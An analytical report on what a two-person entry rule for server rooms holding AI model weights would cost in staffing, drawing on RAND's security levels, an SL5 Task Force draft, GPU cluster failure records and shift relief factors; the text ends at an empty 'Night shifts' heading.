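# Staffing and Operating Costs of a Two-Person Entry Rule in Round-the-Clock AI Data Centers

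## What would a two-person rule for AI server rooms require?

A *two-person rule* requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone is in a protected room. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons and to their most sensitive cryptographic keys, so that anyone who wants to steal or sabotage something must first find an accomplice. Since 2024, two groups working on the security of advanced AI have proposed a two-person rule for data centers, the buildings full of servers where AI models train and run. Data centers need hands-on repair at all hours, so the rule adds to wage and contract costs and to waiting time. How much it adds depends first on what the rule says, and the proposals leave much of that open.

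A two-person rule is meant to protect a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The American research organization RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model on. The stolen copy then runs without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

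### Where the weights are

A model's weights are in the servers as well as in storage, so a two-person rule can't be limited to a storage vault, where it would be cheap. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) explain why the weights are there in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and the hardware often has to load the model's weights onto its processors to produce a single token. These processors are mostly GPUs, which do most AI computation. The weights are therefore kept in fast memory that the manufacturer packages with each GPU, both during training and when the model is writing answers.

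Large models are also spread across many GPUs. RAND put the biggest models of 2024 in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which is too much for one GPU's memory, so operators split a model across the GPUs of a *node* (one server, commonly holding eight GPUs) or across several nodes. A service with many users runs many copies of the model at once, and every node holds a whole copy or a slice of one. Even a slice is worth guarding, because RAND warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, and that a thief could shrink each weight to four bits and still have a model that performs decently.

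A *weight-holding room* is any server room in which a machine stores weights or has them in memory while running the model. In a data center that serves one developer's models, that can be most of the server floor. Staff enter a server hall when something in it breaks, so they can't choose the timing as they could with a vault.

### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose

RAND sorted security measures into five levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker than the last. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest, describes a system that could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL4, guards and electronic systems watch every route to the machines around the clock, so that neither one person nor two together can reach them without further approval or validation. The operator logs every access on paper and digitally, and keeps third parties out.

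SL4's wording covers only entry to the room, so a technician with the required approval could work inside alone. SL5 closes this gap by requiring "supervised access for everyone", which means that nobody, however senior or well vetted, may interact with the system alone. It also adds routine device inspections, which bring people into the room.

RAND drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, who disagreed most about the upper levels, SL4 and SL5. The most controversial measures at these levels were those likely to do substantial harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. The experts differed widely on how useful, necessary and expensive such measures would be.

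The second proposal comes closer to a specification. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit, founded in March 2025, that draws on staff from AI companies, data center operators and government. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, wrote its first draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, as an overlay: a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. The control that matters here has the number PE-2(3). NIST's base text limits unescorted access to people with suitable clearances or authorizations and lets each organization choose which. The draft fills in that choice and goes further:

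- Only people with the draft's highest clearance, SenL-5, may enter the protected area unescorted.
- "Two authorized individuals must be present at all times."
- Everyone else, including vendors and people with the next-highest clearance, needs a SenL-5 holder as a continuous escort, who logs all activities.

An *authorized person* is someone whom the organization has vetted and approved to be in the room without an escort. An *escort* is an authorized person who stays with and watches someone who lacks that approval. The second person must be authorized too. Candidates for SenL-5 fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, they and their references are interviewed, and the organization screens them again every 13 months. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but a site that needs two authorized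 people at every hour of the week, with cover for leave and sickness, has a reason to approve more. Sites can reduce this conflict, though not remove it, by allowing people into the room without giving them permission to read the weights.

The draft has since changed at least once. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a page in an unofficial web copy, lists an update on June 4, 2026, with the version number still 0.1. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, in the same copy, still calls for "two-person integrity", so the requirement seems to have survived, though the wording of PE-2(3) may have changed.

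The draft applies the rule to "Red Zones", which include more than the rooms that hold weights. Any system with network access to the protected information must be in a Red Zone. This includes research machines outside the "Weight Enclaves", the draft's name for systems with direct access to the weights, and offices where staff log on to the isolated network. Most of the expense comes from server halls overnight, when there are usually too few cleared staff present to meet a two-person rule. Offices that already have enough cleared staff during the day can meet it at no extra cost.

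Encryption cannot yet replace a two-person rule. RAND's SL4 calls for confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a hardware-protected area. If that protection held against someone with tools and time at the rack, a lone technician would pose much less risk. But RAND found in 2024 that the GPU versions lacked protection against physical attack, and Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial vendors still exclude such attacks from what their products defend against.

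### Cheaper practices with similar names

Security documents use two-person language for several practices that cost far less than keeping two people in a room. The SL5 draft itself includes one of these, dual authorization (control AC-3(2)), which NIST also calls two-person control. It requires two people to approve a privileged command before a computer executes it. RAND has a similar requirement, from SL3 upward, for making a full copy of the weights. The approvers can be in different cities, so the operator does not need to add anyone to the data center's night shift.

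Another variant applies at the entrance. The Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* defines a "two-person rule" as requiring two authorized people, with separate cards, keys or PINs, to get into a highly sensitive area. That wording doesn't require the second person to stay, so a guard could badge a technician in and walk back to the desk. The second person would then spend a few minutes on each *entry* (one visit by one or more people to a weight-holding room, for any purpose), whereas a rule of continuous presence would occupy them for the whole repair.

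Ordinary escorting is older and more familiar than a two-person rule. Under the manual for government systems from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, a person who is not on the list for unescorted access may enter a top-secret area only if the entry is logged and someone on the list accompanies them. One escort is enough, and the purpose is to control outsiders. A two-person rule also controls insiders, so it changes the staffing of routine work that involves no visitors. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* is less strict than either, recommending only that organizations limit entry to authorized personnel, which allows an authorized person to enter alone.

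### The readings on which the cost depends

PE-2(3) takes up two sentences, and an operator trying to write a shift roster from them would have to settle several points alone.

The largest is the phrase "at all times". Taken literally, it puts two people in every Red Zone permanently, even when there is no work to do. Each room would then have two *posts*, positions that someone must fill during every scheduled hour, and filling one post around the clock takes several employees. (The number per post is the *relief factor*.) The milder reading is that two people must be present whenever anyone is. Other parts of the draft support this reading. They require motion detectors inside Red Zones and set two deadlines for answering alarms, one of which concerns material locked in containers while a room is unoccupied. These provisions would be of little use if the rooms were always occupied. The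 milder reading is also the usual meaning of a two-person rule. A site that follows it pays for the second person only when someone has a reason to go in, plus the cost of keeping that person within reach.

The rule must also specify whether it requires two people per room or two per task. If two nodes fail at opposite ends of a large hall, two technicians can each repair one under a per-room rule, but a per-task rule requires four technicians to repair both at once. With only two, the site has to repair the nodes one after the other, which lengthens the second node's *time to repair*, the time from a hardware failure until the machine is back in service, including waiting.

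Line of sight matters for the same reason. PE-2(3) does not specify whether the two people must be able to see each other or only both be inside the room. The rule's purpose suggests the stricter reading, since a colleague behind four rows of racks cannot notice someone opening the wrong server. The draft also requires shielded metal enclosures around the racks that process protected models, which makes watching harder. In a large hall, a line-of-sight requirement means in practice that each task needs two people, rather than each room.

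When a vendor's engineer comes in with a SenL-5 escort to replace a failed part, two people are in the room but only one is authorized. A lenient reading would count the engineer as the second person, while a strict reading would require another authorized person, so the visit would occupy three people. The text supports the strict reading, since it requires two *authorized* individuals and treats the engineer as someone who lacks authorization. The same would hold for *remote hands*, paid work on a customer's equipment by the staff of the data center that houses it, unless those staff held the clearance themselves. PE-2(3) sets no limit on how many visitors one escort may watch, so a team of four vendor engineers might need two authorized people or considerably more.

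The number of people in the room under each combination works out as follows.

| Reading | One staff technician replaces a part | One vendor engineer makes a repair | Two staff repairs at once, far apart in one hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary escorting, no two-person rule | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two per room, visitor counts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two per room, visitor does not count | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two per task, visitor does not count | 2 | 3 | 4 |

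At a site that leaves most repairs to vendors and already escorts them, the rule would change little if the vendor counts as one of the two people. If the vendor doesn't count, each visit takes three people instead of two. At a site that repairs its own machines, how the rule counts visitors hardly matters, but whether it requires two people per room or two per task matters a great deal on busy days.

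Two smaller points also affect costs. The draft requires the second person to have a clearance but no technical skill, so a cleared guard could fill the role at a guard's wage. But a guard might not be able to tell a legitimate repair from a theft, so an operator that takes the rule's purpose seriously may want a second technician, who can at least help with the work. The draft also requires vestibules with interlocking doors and tailgating sensors at every entrance. If a vestibule admits one person at a time, the first person through is briefly alone inside, so either the doors must handle pairs or the rule needs a short grace period.

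### Rack, room or building

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a Weight Enclave must be separated from everything else by rack, by room or by building. With separation by rack, the enclave could be a row of locked, shielded cabinets in a larger hall. A rule tied to the cabinets would require two people only when someone opened one, and an electrician could work alone to replace a light fitting elsewhere in the hall. With separation by room, the electrician would also need a second person. Separation by building could extend the rule to corridors and workshops, and perhaps to plant rooms, because the draft also leaves open how far Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Mechanics would need a second person with them to service any such equipment inside the boundary.

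PE-2(3) currently applies the two-person rule at the edge of the Red Zone, not the edge of the enclave, so separating racks would save labor only if a later version moved the rule to the cabinet door. RAND also allows protected setups that range from a single device to a full data center, but its SL4 prohibits machines that hold weights from sharing a room with untrusted devices. A cloud provider must therefore offer at least a separate room for the customer's hardware to meet SL4. A locked cabinet in a hall full of other companies' servers would fail that requirement, even if the SL5 Task Force allowed it.

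### What is binding today

None of these texts requires a private data center to keep two people in a server room. RAND states that its benchmarks are a way to judge which measures go with which degree of protection, not a standard, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The SL5 draft is voluntary and states that significant refinement is expected. It also leaves certification to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, and lists as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. This affects cost because a company that certifies itself also chooses its own reading of PE-2(3), and some jobs need twice as many people under one reading as under another.

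Government guidance does not yet cover entry to AI server rooms. NIST published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026 and took comments until September 25. The draft is voluntary for private organizations. It covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the personnel to a separate initiative, so federal guidance on who may be near the machines would have to come from that initiative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from February 2026, presents its near-term advice as a stopgap until there is a standard specific to AI data centers. It recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding an overlay, which is how the SL5 Task Force built its draft.

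An AI developer that rents space in someone else's data center, or a government agency that buys AI services, can require a two-person rule by contract without waiting for a regulator. The contract would have to specify what PE-2(3) leaves open, because the data center's owner could not quote a price without those details.

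## How often does someone have to enter the server rooms of a GPU cluster?

If a two-person rule applies only while someone is in the room, its cost depends heavily on how often people go in. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, published failure rates suggest roughly 10 to 25 unplanned repairs a day. Papers about such clusters usually give a much higher number. For example, *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing broken machines, reports a mean time to failure of 15 to 18 minutes at that size, or 80 to 96 failures a day. But those failures are stoppages of a training job, and software clears many of them without anyone entering the room. People also go in for planned work, and the inspections that RAND suggests could take more hours than the repairs.

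### Interruptions, faults and repairs

Thousands of GPUs work in step to train a large model, so one failed GPU usually stops the whole job. Each stop is called an *interruption*, and its cause may be a *hardware fault* (a broken or misbehaving part) or a bug in the training code. Operators can clear many hardware faults remotely by resetting the GPU or rebooting the node. Someone has to enter the server room only when a fault requires physical work, such as swapping a board or replacing a cable.

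The largest detailed record comes from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs that was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day. The paper classes 78% of the interruptions as hardware-related. GPU memory was the most common cause, at 23%, followed by devices on the server's internal data connections, at 18%.

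The share of interruptions that needed a repair was probably lower than the 78%. The categories that name a physical part, from GPU memory to network cables, add up to only 60%, so the 78% must include vaguer ones. Some of the failed storage drives had a firmware bug. One bad machine can also stop a job many times. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted data to just seven servers, after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days, so a technician would have had only seven machines to deal with.

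Interruptions have also become rarer per server. In 2024, when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At eight GPUs per server, that is 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day, so the newer rate is about 40% lower. Faulty computation by GPUs, once the most common cause of interruptions, now accounts for 7.4% of them. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the decline to earlier work on specific failures and to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

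### How many failures need a person at the rack?

None of the records below measures this share directly, but several of them limit it.

At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, software responds to failures by trying remedies in a fixed order. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 training jobs, each on 9,600 GPUs or more. Restarting the job on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures, and undoing a recent code change fixed another 9.2%. Together, these two remedies fixed almost a third of the failures without anyone entering the server room.

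Removing machines from the job fixed a further 32.5%. Removed machines are the most likely to get a visit, but many of them are healthy. When ByteDance's system can't quickly identify the faulty machine, it deliberately removes more machines than necessary, because a search would leave thousands of GPUs idle. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of testing showed that only two had defective GPUs.

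The share of failures that a restart can fix varies a lot between clusters. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures. At most 27% would then need a technician, compared with at most 68% at ByteDance. The actual shares would be lower, because a reset or a reboot would fix some of the remaining failures.

Some form of restart was the standard remedy for most of the failures in a smaller record. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean infrastructure software company Lablup, covers 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 nodes during the second half of 2025. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of them produced one of Nvidia's numbered error codes. The standard remedy for each of those codes, including the one for a GPU that the node can no longer detect, is to restart the program, reset the GPU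 or reboot the node. The other seven were two unreachable machines and five miscellaneous problems, such as a node that had slowed down.

A reboot doesn't always fix the problem permanently, though. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one node that lost contact with GPUs three times in ten months and another that did so twice in about a month, and argues that such nodes are unlikely to recover on their own. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a node out of a job. Some reboots that seem to work therefore only delay a repair, and a few machines probably account for a large share of the visits.

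### IBM's count of crashed machines

A count of broken machines is more useful for estimating entries than a count of stopped jobs. The figure people cite is that 2 to 5% of nodes fail each month. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper on keeping models running after a failure, repeats it as the share of nodes that "experience hardware failures each month".

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), the original source, counts only hosts (nodes) that crashed. On average, about 2% of them crashed per month over two years, and as many as 5% in the worst case.

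Most of these crashes led to hands-on work. The main cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, and failed links between GPUs were a less frequent cause. In both cases IBM had to take the system out of the cluster for repair or replacement, usually by the vendor. IBM's own staff replaced failed memory modules, which was quicker. The crash count excludes the most frequent problem, a slowdown in the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. A reset fixed this problem at least 95% of the time.

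IBM's count is still likely to be low for a new cluster, for two reasons. It leaves out faults that need a technician but don't crash the node, such as a dead network port or a failed power feed. In one case, a faulty power card in a single node made a job on 768 GPUs run almost three times slower without crashing the node. IBM's figures also come from a system built with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which the newer H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU, although a restart clears some of these. IBM's worst case may therefore be a better estimate for current hardware than its average.

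### A worked example for 100,000 GPUs

The number of entries follows from a short formula:

**entries per day = machines × failures per machine per day × share needing hands + planned entries per day**

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 nodes of eight GPUs each. If nodes crash at IBM's average rate and every crashed node needs hands-on work, the first part of the formula gives 12,500 × 0.02 ÷ 30 × 1, or about 8 node repairs a day. The worst-case rate of 5% gives about 21 a day.

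The same scaling turns the other records into much larger numbers, because they count other things.

| Record | What it counts | Number per day at 12,500 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs | Failures that stop the job | 80 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs, 2025 | Failures of any kind, most with a software remedy | 61 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs, 2024 | Unexpected interruptions | 47 |
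| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs, 2026 | Interruptions | 29 |
| IBM, worst case | Crashed nodes | 21 |
| IBM, two-year average | Crashed nodes | 8 |

An operator that planned its staffing around 60 or 80 failures a day would hire enough people for several times as many visits as it needed. Lablup's record is also small. Its 17 failures in 55 days are consistent with a true average of about 10 to 27 over such a period, which scales to between 36 and 98 failures a day. Lablup's record is compatible with IBM's count if between one in seven and one in three of the failures needed a technician.

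Meta's two entries in the table are inconsistent. Scaling the rate at 32,000 GPUs up to 100,000 gives 29 interruptions a day, but Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at that size, or 80 a day. Either larger jobs stop more often per server, or the two figures cover different events. Either way, job interruptions are a poor basis for forecasting repairs.

The restart figures from the 256-GPU study and from ByteDance allow a rough check. They imply that at most 27 to 68% of failures need hands-on repair. If so, Meta's 29 interruptions a day would lead to at most 8 to 20 repairs a day, almost the same as IBM's range. The match is partly luck, since the shares and the rate come from different companies' clusters, but it makes a true figure of 60 repairs a day look unlikely.

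The number of entries differs somewhat from the number of repairs. A technician may fix three nodes in one visit, particularly if the site doesn't repair broken nodes immediately. A wrong diagnosis adds entries, because someone has to go back after replacing a part that was fine. According to *HardwareDx*, operators write their repair rules partly to avoid unnecessary hardware swaps.

Staffing also depends on when and where repairs are needed. Hardware fails day and night, so about a third of the repairs, or three to seven, would come up during an eight-hour night shift. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably occupies several buildings. With four buildings, each would have only two to five node repairs a day. A second person would then spend most of a shift waiting, but might be too far from the next building to help there.

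### Cables and optical parts

IBM's crash count leaves out most network faults, so repairs to cables and to the optical transceivers that connect fiber to the machines have to be added to it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes production figures from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month. With one such link per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 57 link failures a month, or about two a day. At Alibaba, 0.051% of switches had a critical error or crash each month, so even 4,000 switches would add only about two events a month.

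Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first job failure in less than half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. That is about 55 link failures a day, almost thirty times Alibaba's rate. The five-year lifetime is an assumption made to illustrate a point about scale, whereas Alibaba's rate comes from machines in use. Meta's record supports the lower rate, since switches and cables caused 5.3% of its interruptions, which would be one or two a day at 12,500 nodes.

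Some network links and switches recover without help, so ByteDance's software waits for repeated alerts before it removes a machine over a network problem. Because some link failures don't need a visit, two visits a day is a reasonable allowance for links between servers and switches. Links between switches would require more visits, unless they run outside the rooms that hold the model weights.

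### How long does a repair take?

Hands-on time matters as much as the number of repairs, because a second person who has to stay is occupied for the whole visit. Studies of training failures are a poor guide to hands-on time because they measure how soon the job runs again, and a job can restart on a spare machine within minutes while the broken one sits untouched for days. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* gives only the comparison between memory module repairs and the slower vendor repairs.

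Maintenance tickets give a closer estimate of how often staff enter. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) analyzes tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Hardware faults made up 41% of them, software faults 46%, and faults in the building or its environment 13%. Each ticket records when the fault occurred, and some also record when staff closed the ticket. But the time between the two also includes diagnosis and waiting for a spare part or a technician, so a job that took 40 minutes at the rack could have a ticket that was open for two days. Door and badge records would be a better source, since they show how long people were in the room.

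Until an operator supplies such records, any estimate has to assume how long a repair takes. If each repair takes one technician one hour, 8 to 21 node repairs a day would take 8 to 21 hours of labor. At three hours each, they would take 25 to 63 hours. A second person who only watched would double these totals.

### Planned work

Installing servers in a new hall is the easiest planned work to fit around the two-person rule. The hall holds no weights yet, so crews can work under ordinary access rules. Replacement is harder because the old machines may still be running a model in the same hall. If a site replaced each node after five years, it would install an average of seven nodes a day across the cluster. These would probably arrive in large batches, which one crew could install in a few long visits.

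Technicians also have to repair and service cooling and power equipment. ByteDance's tickets include about one building or environmental fault for every three hardware faults. At the same ratio, the 100,000-GPU example would have another three to seven jobs a day, though some would be in plant rooms outside the protected area. Cooling problems seldom stop a training job, and Meta attributed only two of its 678 interruptions to them. But that is little guide to how often the equipment is serviced, because routine servicing is meant to prevent such failures. Each site sets its own cleaning schedule. Cleaning ten halls weekly, for example, means one or two entries a day.

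Security rules add entries too. Under RAND's SL3, whose measures also apply at SL4 and SL5, guards or other staff should sweep the premises for intruders frequently, for example every hour, and search for unauthorized devices about once a month. If the hourly sweep meant walking through every room that holds weights, each room would have 24 extra entries a day. A site with ten such rooms would have 240, many times the number of repairs, and each would need two people under a two-person rule. RAND doesn't specify whether it would be enough to patrol the corridors and rely on motion detectors inside the rooms. An operator would want to settle that before deciding how many guards it needs.

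The most demanding planned task is the equipment inspection required at SL5. RAND wants people to check devices meticulously and frequently ("e.g., weekly") for drill holes, bugs, replaced cables and anything else that doesn't belong. The requirement covers only devices in what RAND calls the completely isolated network, where it expected companies to train models and do at least part of their research. It expected the machines that serve customers to keep the weights inside tamper-proof modules instead, but in 2024 it knew of no such module.

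Suppose that all 12,500 nodes are in the isolated network and that an inspector spends two minutes on each. One round then takes 417 hours. A week has 168 hours, so completing a round every week would require two or three people walking the rows around the clock. The two-minute assumption is generous to the operator because it allows only for a look at the outside of each node and its cables, and the total leaves out switches and storage. If inspectors had to slide out and open each node, at ten minutes per node, a round would take over 2,000 hours.

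Even at two minutes, inspection would probably take more time than repair. At IBM's average crash rate, the cluster needs 58 node repairs a week, and each would have to take more than seven hours for total repair time to equal inspection time. At the worst-case rate, it needs 146 a week, and each would have to take almost three hours.

How much labor the second person adds to inspections depends on whether the rule applies to rooms or to tasks. If it requires two people per room, two inspectors can work on separate rows in the same hall and satisfy it without extra labor. If it requires two people per task, a round takes 833 hours. Either way, the site can schedule inspections for the day shift and cover many nodes in one long entry. A node that fails at three in the morning requires a night entry unless the site is willing to leave it broken until the day shift arrives.

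## How many employees does it take to have two people available day and night?

Keeping two people available at every hour of the year takes 10 or 11 employees, because keeping one post filled takes about five. The number a site has to hire depends on its current staff. A site with one technician on duty all night already has about half the employees it needs, and a site that always has several people working in the same hall may already have all of them. A large cluster may need several pairs if its buildings are far apart or several machines break at once.

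### From posts to employees

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people before accounting for leave and illness. The relief factor adds cover for those absences, and the two common ways to calculate it give different answers.

One way starts from crews. Miller (2011), in *Staffing of Regular, Cyclic 24/7 Operations*, a white paper for the US pipeline safety regulator, recommends four crews that take turns, with each person working 42 hours a week on average. Miller's example allows each employee 52 days a year away from the post: 10 public holidays and 14 days each of annual leave, sick leave and training. Adding these to the 364 days of the schedule and dividing by 364 gives a ratio of 1.14, so one post needs:

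**4 crews × 1.14 = 4.56 employees**

The other way starts from hours. Liebert and Miller (2001), in *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails*, divide the 8,760 hours in a year by the hours that one employee is actually available. (This is a different Miller.) A 40-hour week comes to 2,086 hours a year, and the same 52 days off, at eight hours each, take away 416:

**8,760 ÷ (2,086 − 416) = 5.25 employees**

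A little under half of the gap comes from the crew method's use of a 42-hour week instead of a 40-hour one. The rest comes from how the methods treat leave. The crew method spreads 52 days of absence over all 364 days of the schedule, but someone who works 42 hours a week in eight-hour shifts is scheduled for only 273 of those days. Measured against 273 days, the same absences give a ratio of 1.24. The hours method is therefore safer for a budget, provided the employer counts leave in hours. If a site runs 12-hour shifts and still grants 52 days off, each day off leaves 12 hours to fill and the factor rises to 6.0.

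The most closely argued figures for annual hours per worker come from air traffic control. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) reports that the finance office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts on 1,602 hours a year from each controller, while a joint group of FAA managers and the controllers' union counts on 1,367. Almost 90% of the difference is time for training, meetings and other duties away from the screen. The FAA's timekeeping records are too incomplete to show which figure is right. Cleared technicians would also have duties away from their regular work, including the repeat screening that the SL5 draft requires every 13 months.

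| Basis | Hours available per employee per year | Employees for one post | Employees for two posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's four crews | about 1,900 (implied) | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Liebert and Miller's sample jail | 1,707 to 1,782 | 4.9 to 5.1 | 9.8 to 10.3 |
| Hours method with Miller's 52 days | 1,670 | 5.25 | 10.5 |
| FAA finance office | 1,602 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| FAA managers and union | 1,367 | 6.4 | 12.8 |

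By most of these figures, two posts need between 9 and 11 employees. Filling both posts around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year. If each employee works 1,670 hours, nine would need to work 17% overtime, ten would need to work 5%, and eleven would have some time to spare. Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, advises keeping overtime below 10%, which rules out nine.

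Miller accepts nine controllers for two desks, but only if the controller at one desk can deal with safety problems at the other. A two-person rule doesn't allow one person to cover both posts. Where training takes a lot of time, Miller suggests a fifth crew, which would bring the total for two posts to ten. The rotation then includes a week of day work, which a data center could use for training or inspections.

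### Who is on site already?

Van Loo works for Uptime Institute, which certifies and surveys data centers. Uptime recommends having at least one or two qualified operators on site at all hours in buildings designed for high reliability. In 2015, two or three people per shift was one of the larger staffs it typically saw. These operators look after power and cooling. A site may also have server technicians, but judging from these figures, many data centers have had only one or two people working at night.

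A site that has one technician on duty at all hours, but nobody else who can serve as the second person, has to add a round-the-clock post, which takes 5.25 employees. A site that lacks a second person only at night has to add 1.75 employees for an eight-hour night post (2,920 hours a year) or 2.6 for a 12-hour post. A site that has no staff at night and wants to start repairing machines then would need twice as many night employees, but the two-person rule would account for only half of them.

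Counting the people in the building can overstate how many are available. At one data center that Van Loo describes, two or three people were on duty around the clock, but only two people on the entire staff were qualified to run the equipment. The others had jobs elsewhere in the building. Clearances could cause the same problem if only one person on a full night shift is authorized.

The best candidates for the second person are people on site whose work can wait. A guard with the right clearance can fill the role for a 20-minute cable swap only if the guard's own post can stand empty that long. Otherwise, the site needs another guard, and the saving disappears. Van Loo lists escorting visitors among the normal duties of shift staff, along with rounds and answering alarms, and notes that these duties seldom fill a shift.

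### Several rooms and several repairs

One pair is enough for one job at a time. When jobs overlap, the number of people needed depends on whether the rule requires two people per room or two per task, and on where the jobs are. The table shows the number of people at work and, in parentheses, roughly how many employees it takes to keep that many on duty at all hours.

| Repairs under way | No rule | Two per room | Two per task |
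|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 (5) | 2 (11) | 2 (11) |
| Two in the same hall | 2 (11) | 2 (11) | 4 (21) |
| Two in separate halls | 2 (11) | 4 (21) | 4 (21) |
| Four in the same hall | 4 (21) | 4 (21) | 8 (42) |

Under a per-room rule, the extra cost comes from technicians working in separate halls. Four people working alone in four halls would break the rule, so the site would have to double their number or have them work in pairs, covering two halls at a time. A manager can reduce the cost by holding repairs until two are needed in the same hall, so that two technicians can each do one. Under a per-task rule, this reduces walking but not labor, because each repair still requires two people.

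Read literally, the SL5 draft would require two people in every protected room at all times, which takes far more employees than keeping two people available. A site with ten halls would have 20 posts and need about 105 employees to fill them.

### Breaks

When one member of a pair leaves the room, the other has to leave too. An eight-hour shift for an FAA controller includes a 30-minute meal and two 15-minute breaks. A pair of technicians who take the same breaks together can work at most seven of the eight hours. Both also have to leave when one needs to fetch a spare part or use the toilet, so a pair has a reason to collect everything it needs before going in.

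Most server repairs can pause for a half-hour break. The site needs a third person to cover breaks if the work can't stop, such as containing a coolant leak, or if the rule is read literally, so that the room must never be empty. The FAA's joint group with the controllers' union uses a factor of 1.3 controllers per position for an eight-hour shift with breaks. At that ratio, two posts need 2.6 people, which in practice means three on every shift and about 16 employees instead of 11. At a larger site, one relief person can cover several pairs in turn, so the extra cost per pair falls.

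Liebert and Miller ask jail managers to mark whether each post needs cover during breaks or can stand empty. A data center could do the same for each type of repair, and would probably find that few types justify a third person all night.

### Combining cover and workload

The site needs enough people to guarantee that a pair is available, and enough to do the work. The same people can meet both needs, so the larger number applies:

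**pairs on duty = the larger of (pairs needed for guaranteed cover) and (hours of paired work per day ÷ hours one pair can work per day), plus a margin for bunching**

The FAA sets staffing for its control facilities in much the same way. It calculates one number from traffic, a second from a limit on average time at the screen, and a third from the minimum number of controllers required on watch, then uses the largest.

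The examples below apply the formula to the cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which has 8 to 21 node repairs a day, under a per-task rule. They assume that each repair takes one to three hours and that a single team can reach every hall. Three shifts a day, each with one pair working seven hours, provide 21 hours of paired work.

| Repairs a day | Hours per repair | Pairs before the margin | Pairs with the margin | Employees |
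|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| 21 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 53 |

The table includes a margin because machines don't fail at even intervals. With 21 three-hour repairs a day, an average of 2.6 pairs would be at work, but if failures arrived at random, more than three repairs would be under way 27% of the time. The table includes enough pairs that, if every repair started immediately, the number under way would exceed the number of pairs less than 10% of the time. Some repairs would still have to wait. With eight one-hour repairs a day, for example, a single pair is busy a third of the time, so about a third of new repairs would be delayed. Real failures may cluster more than random ones, since one cooling fault can damage many nodes. An operator willing to let more repairs wait needs fewer pairs, but its broken machines will sit idle longer.

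Without the rule, one technician replaces each pair, so the same calculation gives half as many people. The rule adds between 5 and 26 employees in these examples. The range is wide mostly because the time per repair is uncertain.

The distance between buildings can affect staffing more than the workload does. If the cluster occupies four buildings and each must have its own pair, the site needs eight posts and 42 employees. Even at 21 three-hour repairs a day, each building has only 16 hours of work for a pair that can provide 21. More reliable machines would not reduce the number of pairs, because each building needs one however few repairs there are. If one pair can drive between buildings in ten minutes, the operator can use the figures in the table instead.

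SL5's weekly equipment inspections, at the earlier estimate of 417 hours a week, would require 13 employees, or 26 under a per-task rule. Under a per-room rule, inspectors working around the clock could also serve as second people, because a technician could enter a hall where an inspector was already working. With enough inspectors spread across the halls, the site might need few extra people for repairs.

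### Night shifts

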